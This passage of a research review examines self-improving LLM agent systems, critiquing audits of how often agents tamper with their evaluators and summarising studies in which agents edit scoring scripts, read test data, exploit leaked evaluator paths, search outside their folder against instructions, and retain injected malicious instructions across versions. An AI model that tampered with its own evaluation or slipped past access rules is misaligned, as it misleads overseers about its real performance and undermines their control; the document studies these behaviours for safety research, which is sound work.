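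These scores may not carry over to real changes, because a model from Luna's own family wrote the planted edits and real tampering may look different. The researchers also inspected a sample of Luna's findings on real changes by hand and describe that check in a supplement, but they report Luna's rates without correcting them for errors.

### The rates in five systems

ADAS is the project behind Meta Agent Search, Gödel Agent's strongest competitor. ScientistOne is an automated research system that doesn't rewrite its own harness, though its agents modify their workspaces and shared settings. Wang and colleagues included it as a borderline case. They used only the main runs from each system's original paper.

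| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 |

The totals imply roughly 450 iterations for Hyperagents but about 55 for ScientistOne, so chance alone could move the ScientistOne figure by more than ten points in either direction.

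The types of finding also differed between systems. Execution code accounted for 42% of findings in ADAS and evaluation code for 59% in Hyperagents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% concerned recording. The removed log markers also belong in that category, although that case came from a side experiment. Almost half of AFlow's findings concerned results attributed to the wrong source or version. Wang and colleagues conclude that each system has its own profile of tampering. Differences this large may well be real, but Luna's unreliable labels make the exact percentages doubtful.

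### How many findings could be false alarms

Even an error rate of 6.3% per harmless edit can cause many iterations to be wrongly counted as tampered, because Luna needs to flag only one edit in an iteration for it to count. If an iteration contains ten harmless edits and Luna's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.937^10, or about 48%. With twenty harmless edits, the chance is about 73%, almost exactly the rate for Hyperagents.

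A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a share t of iterations contains one tampering edit each, and every iteration also contains n harmless edits. Then:

share flagged = 1 − (1 − 0.749 × t) × 0.937^n

Solving for t gives the true share of tampered iterations that would produce each reported rate:

| System | Reported rate | True rate if n = 5 | True rate if n = 10 | True rate if n = 20 |
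|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 100% | 94% | 58% |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 85% | 66% | 4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 65% | 39% | 0% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The model can't produce the ADAS rate exactly with n = 5, or the rates in the cells marked 0%. Those cells show the nearest possible value.)

The table shows that the reported rates are compatible with very different amounts of tampering. Its figures are not estimates of the real rates, because n differs between systems and between iterations. AFlow's changes, for example, may contain only one or two edits, in which case some of its findings are probably real. The table also weakens the ranking of the systems, because a system that makes larger changes gives the auditor more chances to raise a false alarm.

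Two things suggest that false alarms don't explain all the findings. First, the planted harmless edits closely resembled tampering, so Luna probably makes fewer mistakes on ordinary edits, such as a reworded prompt. Second, the findings in ADAS are spread too evenly. If they were all independent false alarms, averaging 1.12 per iteration, only about 69% of iterations would have at least one, but 84.6% did. Something must recur in nearly every iteration. It could be a real fault that ADAS keeps reproducing or a tendency of Luna's, such as reporting one problem whenever someone asks it to look for problems.

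A second auditor could help separate these possibilities. Gemini 3.7 Flash misses most tampering, but it flagged only 0.2% of the harmless edits. At that rate, ten harmless edits would produce a false finding about 2% of the time. If Gemini also flagged a large share of ADAS iterations, false alarms would be an unlikely explanation. People would still have to read a random sample of the findings to decide how many were serious.

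### Evaluation findings in a system with a fixed evaluator

In Hyperagents, the official evaluator was outside the editable boundary, yet about 250 of the 425 findings carry the label "evaluation".

The most likely explanation is that many of them concern evaluation code that the agents wrote for themselves. Zhang and colleagues print several examples in *Hyperagents*. One records each version's score and subtracts the average of the previous five scores from the average of the latest five. Another checks for one-sided predictions. It flagged the version that accepted nearly every paper to the meta agent, and accuracy then rose to 63%. Such code turns output into measurements, so it fits the audit's definition of evaluation, but it is part of the code the agents are allowed to edit.

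Such code can easily break an obligation without anyone cheating. If the meta agent calls the tracker without naming a task, the tracker averages paper-review accuracy with robot-design scores. An auditor could reasonably flag this as a measurement that doesn't support its conclusion. The mistake might mislead later meta agents about what to change, but it couldn't alter the official score or a version's chance of becoming a parent.

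Some findings of tampering may be mislabeled. One of the main tasks in *Hyperagents* was judging papers, so an edit to the task agent's review criteria looks a lot like an edit to an evaluator.

A third possibility is that the meta agents did edit the official evaluation code, but without effect. Each container holds the full repository, and the program strips out such edits, according to Mintlify's *evolution loop*, a documentation page for the released code. The tampering audit could still have counted these edits if it was done before they were removed. Wang and colleagues say they audited the "applied change", which suggests that they read what remained afterwards. But they also describe the applied change as containing every edit proposed in that iteration, so it is unclear whether the audit included the removed edits.

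The Hyperagents logs are public, so other researchers could sort the findings by file to tell which were attempts to change the official evaluator. Those would be in the benchmark folder, while findings elsewhere would concern the agents' own tools. Either way, the flagged edits cannot account for the main results, which come from held-out tasks and a fixed evaluator.

### How long flagged edits survive

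Wang and colleagues also traced the ancestors of the best agent at each iteration and counted the flagged edits that were still active. The final best agents had an average of 5.2 such edits in Hyperagents, 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow, where several had none. The published information on ADAS was not enough to reconstruct its lineages. In the two systems with long runs, some edits from the first ten iterations remained after 80 to 100 iterations.

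This is a good reason to check early changes carefully, but it isn't evidence that tampering helps an agent survive. A child inherits all its parent's code, so any edit, including a harmless one that Luna flagged by mistake, stays in the lineage until a later agent removes it. At the average rate of 0.94 findings per iteration, a Hyperagents lineage would collect 5.2 in five or six generations. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, three generations would be enough to collect 3.5. To find out whether selection favours tampering, researchers would have to compare the best agents with ordinary agents of the same generation, or compare how long flagged and unflagged edits last.

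*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also focuses mainly on persistence. A malicious instruction usually stops affecting an ordinary agent when the session ends, but a self-modifying agent may copy it into its memory, tools or code, where it affects every later version. The paper reports that all 40 attacks tried on Hermes, an open-source framework designed for self-modification, persisted. It also reports that Hermes's security scanner blocked one of them, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure unless the researchers tested the scanner separately. Because the researchers supplied the attacks, the result concerns how long a harmful change lasts, not how often an agent makes one unprompted.

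Lin and colleagues divide the possible attack points into 25 combinations of component and stage. They judge that 17 have no effective defence, 7 have inadequate ones and 1 has a partial defence. These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. The most serious problem they identify is that a safeguard inside the editable code becomes another thing for the system to optimise. They overstate the case in saying that self-evolving agents in general have no unchangeable part to rely on, because the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents both have a fixed evaluator.

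### What changes when an agent can write to its evaluator

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) compares the same agents with and without write access to the evaluator, which shows the effect of permissions in a way that an audit of past runs can't. The agents edited the code for three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and classifying the sentiment of text. Each workspace contained the training script, the evaluation script and the data.

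There were four setups. In one, the agent could change the evaluation script and its training code could read the test data. Two others each blocked one of these routes, and the last blocked both. To lock the evaluator, the researchers computed the score with a clean copy of the code kept outside the workspace. They first ran a scripted attack that tried both routes in every episode:

| Setup | Changed the reported score | Read the test data during training |
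|---|---|---|
| Both routes open | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both protected | 0% | 0% |

Each protection worked only against the kind of attack it was designed to stop. A system with a locked evaluator can therefore still report an inflated score if its training code had access to the answers.

Atinafu and Cohen then ran agents whose prompt only asked them to improve the score. These agents tried to change the evaluation in about half of the episodes, but the file log showed no access to the test data during training. Half of the episodes ended with a compromised score when the evaluator was editable, and none did when it was locked. Locking it added about 25% to 31% to the median running time, largely because of the extra scoring.

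The rate is zero in the locked setup because that setup replaces the agent's reported score with the trusted one. This shows that the lock works, not that the agents behaved differently. The rate of one half combines two agent designs with the same number of episodes each, and it would be exactly one half if one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did. It may therefore reflect how one agent was built rather than a general tendency. The count of attempts also includes any edit to the main evaluation script, even a harmless one.

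The experiment used TinyLlama and a Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters, both far weaker than the models in current self-improving systems. A weak model may break an evaluation script by accident, while a strong one may be better at exploiting the script or at following instructions not to touch it. Although the experiment is good evidence for what write access makes possible, it is a poor guide to how often a current agent would use that access to tamper with its evaluation.

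Atinafu and Cohen were more careful than Wang and colleagues about what counts as proof. They ran 960 control episodes in which the agent made no edits, and the reported and trusted scores still differed in 11 of them. They classed such mismatches as inconclusive without separate evidence of tampering or leaked data, so they had no false positives. But because the control agent changed nothing, these episodes don't show how their method would treat a harmless edit to the evaluator, which is the kind of case that is a problem for Luna.

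### Exposed evaluator paths that agents did not use

Access to an evaluator doesn't always lead to tampering. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system in which language-model agents write programs for assigned tasks. The agents can choose which stored program to build on but can't change how the system scores programs. In one set of experiments, they wrote rules for packing items into bins and scheduling jobs on machines, and the system scored these rules on hidden test cases.

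When a program crashed during scoring, the system returned the full error report, which accidentally revealed where the evaluator was stored in 120 of the 131 crashes. Only an instruction prevented the agents from accessing that location. Peng and colleagues later searched the recorded code and the models' reasoning from all 90 runs, then reviewed every suspicious item by hand. They found no program that used the location and no reasoning that mentioned the evaluator's file.

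Two runs misused the error reports. In one, the agent tested about 150 packing rules on data it had generated itself and returned the rankings in an error message. In the other, a program returned its own internal counters the same way. Neither revealed hidden test data. Both agents belonged to a comparison group that had no tool for running experiments, so they were probably using failed evaluations as a substitute. Agents that did have the tool came closer to cheating in three attempts to work out the hidden test cases from the scores. All three attempts failed, although one agent believed it had succeeded.

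The rate of misconduct in these runs depends on how misconduct is defined. None of the 90 runs used the exposed location, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Including the misused error reports and the attempts to reconstruct the test cases gives at most five runs, or about 6%. Wang and colleagues' definition would probably cover all five, but even that rate is far below those for ADAS or Hyperagents. The comparison is rough because these agents were writing programs for a task, not rewriting their own harness, and because Peng and colleagues counted per run, not per iteration.

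In a separate experiment, the agents had to discover equations from data. In an early run, an error report again revealed the evaluator's location. This time the agent's programs used it to find training data they were not supposed to read, and returned their calculations in error messages. Other agents in the same run then obtained the result through the shared archive. Peng and colleagues shortened the error reports, added a check on submitted programs and repeated the runs for that group.

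In the repeated runs, 14 submissions still tried to extract information from the evaluation, and none succeeded. In another group, which still received full error reports, one agent searched the computer for the evaluator's code despite an instruction to stay in its own folder. It didn't find the code and did not try again. Peng and colleagues note that their access rules depended on the agents' compliance and on checks after the runs, and that enforcing the rules would require an operating-system-level sandbox.

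## Whether control over selection makes a system more autonomous

The table shows which rules each system could write for itself. "People" means researchers wrote the rule and the system could not edit it. "System" includes the language model the system runs on. "None" means there is only one current version to build on.

| System | Proposals | Parent selection | Acceptance rule | Fitness criterion | What stayed fixed | What judged a changed rule |
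|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | System | People, using ratings the system could edit | System and Lenat | Ratings the system could edit | Small protected core | Other heuristics and Lenat |
| Success-story algorithm | System | None | People | People | Rewards, undo rule | Reward rate after the change |
| Gödel machine (theory only) | System | None | People at first, then system | People at first, then system | Hardware | Proof under the current rules |
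| STOP | System | People at first, then system | People at first, then system | People | Utility, language model | Current improver, using the fixed utility |
| Gödel Agent | System | None | System | People | Goal, test answers, language model | The language model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine and main Hyperagents runs | System | People | People | People | Outer loop, evaluator, language model | No rule could change |
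| Hyperagents, selection experiment | System | Random at first, then system | People | People | Acceptance rule, evaluator, language model | Nothing |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | System | People | People | People's tests, plus evaluators the system wrote | Code that runs and scores the search, trusted labels | Score on the trusted labels |
| Double Ratchet | System | None | People | Fault detectors from people and the system | Selection formula, ten labels, language model | The ten labels and the detectors' majority verdict |

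Every system in the table writes its own proposals, but few control much else. Systems that can change how they search don't always have to show that the change helps. STOP and the success-story algorithm scored a new way of searching by its later results, while Hyperagents used each new selection rule without testing it. Changes to the criterion faced stricter checks. Except for Eurisko, each system that could change its criterion needed a proof or a check against labels before adopting a new one. In Lin and colleagues' system, an office-task agent and an evaluator change together without labels, but a fixed reviewer decides which evaluator to keep.

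Chen and colleagues measure how closed an improvement loop is by who validates the changes. A person may review every change, or an automatic signal may approve changes while people audit the results. In a fully closed loop, the system validates and applies its changes without human review. Most of the work they survey combines an automatic signal with human audits. Fully closed loops are rare, and Chen and colleagues consider the most consequential kind to be a loop that rewrites its own definition of "better". Letting a system edit how it selects parents doesn't move it along this scale, because the same evaluator still validates the results.

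### Why a system might need to control its own learning

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, make the most direct case for giving systems more control. Metacognition here means thinking about one's own learning. They divide it into knowing one's abilities and the available ways to learn, planning what to learn and how, and evaluating whether the plan worked. They call metacognition extrinsic when a procedure designed by people does these tasks and intrinsic when the agent does them.

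Liu and van der Schaar give the example of an athlete who takes up a new sport. Simple corrections help at first, but later progress needs subtler training, and eventually the athlete notices that practising alone no longer helps and finds a coach. An agent with a fixed learning procedure can't adjust in this way. They expect it to fail when the tasks change so that a method that relies on checkable answers no longer applies, or when the agent outgrows the method, for example because it has become better at producing solutions than at checking them.

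Liu and van der Schaar support this with three earlier agents. STaR trains on its own successful reasoning under a procedure that people fixed. Voyager plays Minecraft, chooses its own next task and stores what it learns as code. Generative Agents are simulated characters whose reflections on past events shape their later plans. Liu and van der Schaar see more sustained progress where the agent has more control, particularly in the variety of what it learns, but they call these observations preliminary. The three agents do such different things that the comparison can't separate the effect of control from the effect of the task. Voyager also did better when it chose its own tasks than when it followed a curriculum designed by an expert, which is better evidence because the game was the same. However, Voyager didn't choose which version of itself to keep, and it never revised its method of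 learning new skills.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed meta agent limits the search to the improvements its design allows. They also report that progress levelled off within a few hundred turns, and suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be the cause. The frozen language model could equally be the cause. Running the same model with new tasks and evaluators would help distinguish the two explanations.

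*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* describes similar problems with evaluators. A benchmark on which agents already score 98% can barely distinguish a good agent from a better one. Some evaluations are slow or reveal little, and some tasks, such as writing new papers, have no benchmark at all. A program that reviews papers can be checked against conference decisions, however, and the evolved reviewer can then score the writing program's papers.

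This is a good argument against keeping one evaluator forever, but a weaker one for letting the system write the replacement, since people also replace benchmarks that have become too easy. The system's advantage is speed, which matters most if the evaluator has to change several times during one search.

### The standard that returns one level up

When a system replaces its selection criterion, the standard used to approve the replacement, such as the old criterion or a set of trusted labels, stays fixed during that change. People could let the system edit this standard too, but those edits would also need a standard for approval. The chain of standards can end at one that nothing else checks, loop back so that a criterion is used to approve itself, or continue forever. A real run has to stop somewhere, so only the first two are possible. Ancient sceptics raised the same problem about justifying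 beliefs.

The Gödel machine also depends on a standard set from outside. It can adopt a new utility function only if the change counts as an improvement under the current one, so the function that people wrote at the start limits which later ones it can adopt.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar regress of meta agents to argue for letting the meta agent edit itself. This works for generating proposals because a separate evaluator can test the results. If a meta agent rewrites itself badly, its descendants will tend to score badly. Letting an evaluator approve itself removes that test, because a bad evaluator may approve itself as readily as a good one.

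A changing evaluator also makes progress harder to measure. In *DUET* (2026), a solver and the grader that scores it both change from round to round, so a rising average score may come from a better solver, a more lenient grader or easier tasks. Having one grader score the old and new solvers on the same tasks would show whether the solver improved by that grader's standard.

An experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, in which the system evolved provers (agents that write proofs) and the graders that score them, shows how much the choice of grader can matter. A panel of three graders, one of which had evolved in the same system, gave the best evolved prover an average of 4.33 out of 7 and a prover designed by people 4.07. Without the evolved grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. These figures imply that the evolved grader gave the two provers about 4.9 and 4.05.

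That grader was also the most accurate of those tested against human grades, so its scores may reflect real strengths that the other two graders' scores did not. But the search had used evolved graders to choose the prover, so a high score from one of them is weak evidence of better proofs. The averages have standard errors of about 0.4, so even the lead with all three graders could be due to chance.

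Another objection is that a system that rewrites its selection rule may only be replacing one human design with another. The rules that Hyperagents wrote for choosing parents closely follow textbook methods, and Liu and van der Schaar list upper-confidence-bound selection among the techniques that people had already built into agents.

The record of language models that check their own work also counts against autonomy. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. They also cite a study of literary translation by nine models, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and moved the text towards the reviser's own habits instead of correcting the draft's errors. Self-checking works better for explicit constraints, such as a word limit. Almost every new system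 that Chen and colleagues survey bases its critique on an outside signal, such as the result of running code. They describe this as a retreat from autonomy that made the systems more reliable.

### Outside checks and degrees of control

Needing an outside check can't by itself rule out autonomy, because people need such checks too. Scientists repeat one another's experiments, and even independent athletes eventually find a coach. People also face the regress, and they deal with it by revising one standard at a time while relying on the others, rather than by finding a standard that needs no support.

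A self-improving system could help correct its own anchor, though it shouldn't be able to overwrite the labels itself. Suppose an evolved grader's verdicts differ from 12 of the anchor's 200 labels. The system could send those 12 examples to three people, who would label them again without seeing the grader's verdicts. If their labels match the grader's verdicts on nine, those nine anchor labels would be corrected. The same people should also relabel a random sample of the other 188 examples, because checking only the disagreements would miss every error that the grader and the anchor share.

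A sceptic can answer that people have more freedom than these systems. A scientist can dispute a referee's report, send the paper to another journal or persuade colleagues that the usual test is poor. None of the systems in the table can dispute its anchor or look for another. The comparison with people shows that outside checks are compatible with autonomy, but not that these systems have much of it.

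Liu and van der Schaar don't argue for complete independence either. They warn that an agent in full control of its learning could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values. They suggest several ways to share control:

- People and agents can divide the work according to their strengths, much as Lenat and Eurisko did.
- People can set goals and limits and let the agent manage its learning within them, as in Hyperagents.
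- People can hand over control gradually as the agent becomes more capable and trustworthy. No system in the table works this way, since none gained new permissions by performing well.

One objection about borrowed rules is that learning may not be intrinsic if a person programmed the agent to reflect on it. One reply is that all agents start with human help, and what matters is who makes the decisions during learning. An engineer who takes a formula from a textbook still decides to use it, and on this view a meta agent likewise decides to use the rules it borrows.

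The objection still has some force, because making a decision involves more than repeating a familiar answer. If the agent would have installed the same formula whatever the evidence, it has barely assessed its own learning. Researchers could test this with a search in which the textbook rule works badly, for example one where the children of high-scoring agents usually fail. An agent that monitors its own learning should notice and drop the rule. Liu and van der Schaar propose tests of this general kind, which check whether the agent passed over a better available decision, but they note that such tests are difficult in practice.

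### Authorship, effect and authority

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: who wrote a rule (authorship), whether the rule changes the results (effect), and who or what decides what counts as success (authority). A student who writes her own revision timetable has authorship of it, and if her marks rise because of it, the timetable also has an effect. The examiners still have authority, because they decide which answers earn marks. If the school let her choose between two marking schemes that teachers had written, she would have some authority without authorship.

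When parent selection was editable, the meta agent wrote the selection code and adapted it to the archive, but the basic formulas came from people. An effect on performance is unproven, since the median score fell between those of random selection and the handcrafted formula and did not differ significantly from either. The system gained no authority over what counted as success, which in the paper-review task meant agreeing with past conference decisions made by people. Zhang and colleagues warn that if such data contain biases, the system will optimise for them and may make them worse. Choosing different parents can't correct this, because agents are still scored against the biased data.

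A system can still control some of the selection when its parent selection rule is fixed. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent could run an entire evolutionary search within a single turn. For example, it could write ten variants, test them in its own workspace and submit only the best one. In their audit of tampering, Wang and colleagues define selection as any operation that uses results to accept, reject or choose versions, whichever component performs it. By that definition, such an agent would control part of the selection even in the main experiments.

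Zhang and colleagues measure progress in turns, but evolved agents may make more model calls within a turn, up to a time limit. A system that searches inside its turns could therefore look more efficient than it is. It would still have no control over how its submissions are scored, because the evaluator is fixed.

A system that replaces its evaluators writes a larger share of its own selection criteria. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, agents rewrite the evaluators' code, and one evolved grader wrote its own rubric for giving partial credit to proofs.

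Replacing an evaluator affects the search. When a new evaluator takes over, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. After the deletion, the archive's ranking changed and did not return to its earlier order. In a comparison that kept the old scores, the correlation between the earlier and later rankings stayed at 0.90 or higher.

It is less certain whether this produces better agents. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the best agent solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. All reported scores for the evolved coding agents are multiples of 1/28, so the gap could be as small as two tasks. The result for paper writing is stronger. At a similar search cost, four automated reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the evolved writer's papers and 21.8% of the baseline's. One of the reviewers came from the same system,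 but excluding it gives averages of 42.0% and 25.7%. All four are language models and no human reviewer saw the papers, so the result doesn't show that scientists would prefer them.

Authority stays mostly with people, because a new evaluator takes over only if it beats the old one on trusted labels. The researchers describe what this check guarantees with a simple bound. Let Q be an evaluator's exact score on the labels, and suppose every estimate of Q is within η of the true value. Then:

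Q(new evaluator) ≥ Q(old evaluator) − 2η

For example, if the estimates are accurate to within 3 points, a replacement can be at most 6 points worse than the evaluator it replaces. This guarantee applies only to agreement with the labels.

The researchers also chose what to reward reviewers for. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones, so the researchers had their system collect the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted and reward later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer treated both groups about equally and still agreed with 80% of the real decisions, although the change lowered its accuracy somewhat. The system found this reviewer, but the researchers had decided that equal treatment was worth the lost accuracy and that each of those accepted papers should count as a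 mistake, even though some may have been good.

Another experiment in the same paper changed the evaluation without giving the system control over the change. It used the robot task from *Hyperagents*, with a curriculum set by the researchers that, after a while, put larger and larger obstacles in the walking robot's path. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped in the held-out test, compared with three of five without them, and the average score was 0.365 instead of 0.306. Five searches of each kind are too few to establish the gain. If it is real, a changing standard can help even when the system neither designs nor controls the change.

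The system would gain real authority if it could change the trusted labels, or the rule for using them, and nobody could overrule it. It could also take some authority without permission by tampering with its scores, though it is unclear from the audit by Wang and colleagues how often this happens. Successful tampering would give an agent more control over what counts as success but make it worse at the self-assessment that Liu and van der Schaar describe. If an agent records every result as 1.0, its later versions can't use those records to find out which changes worked.
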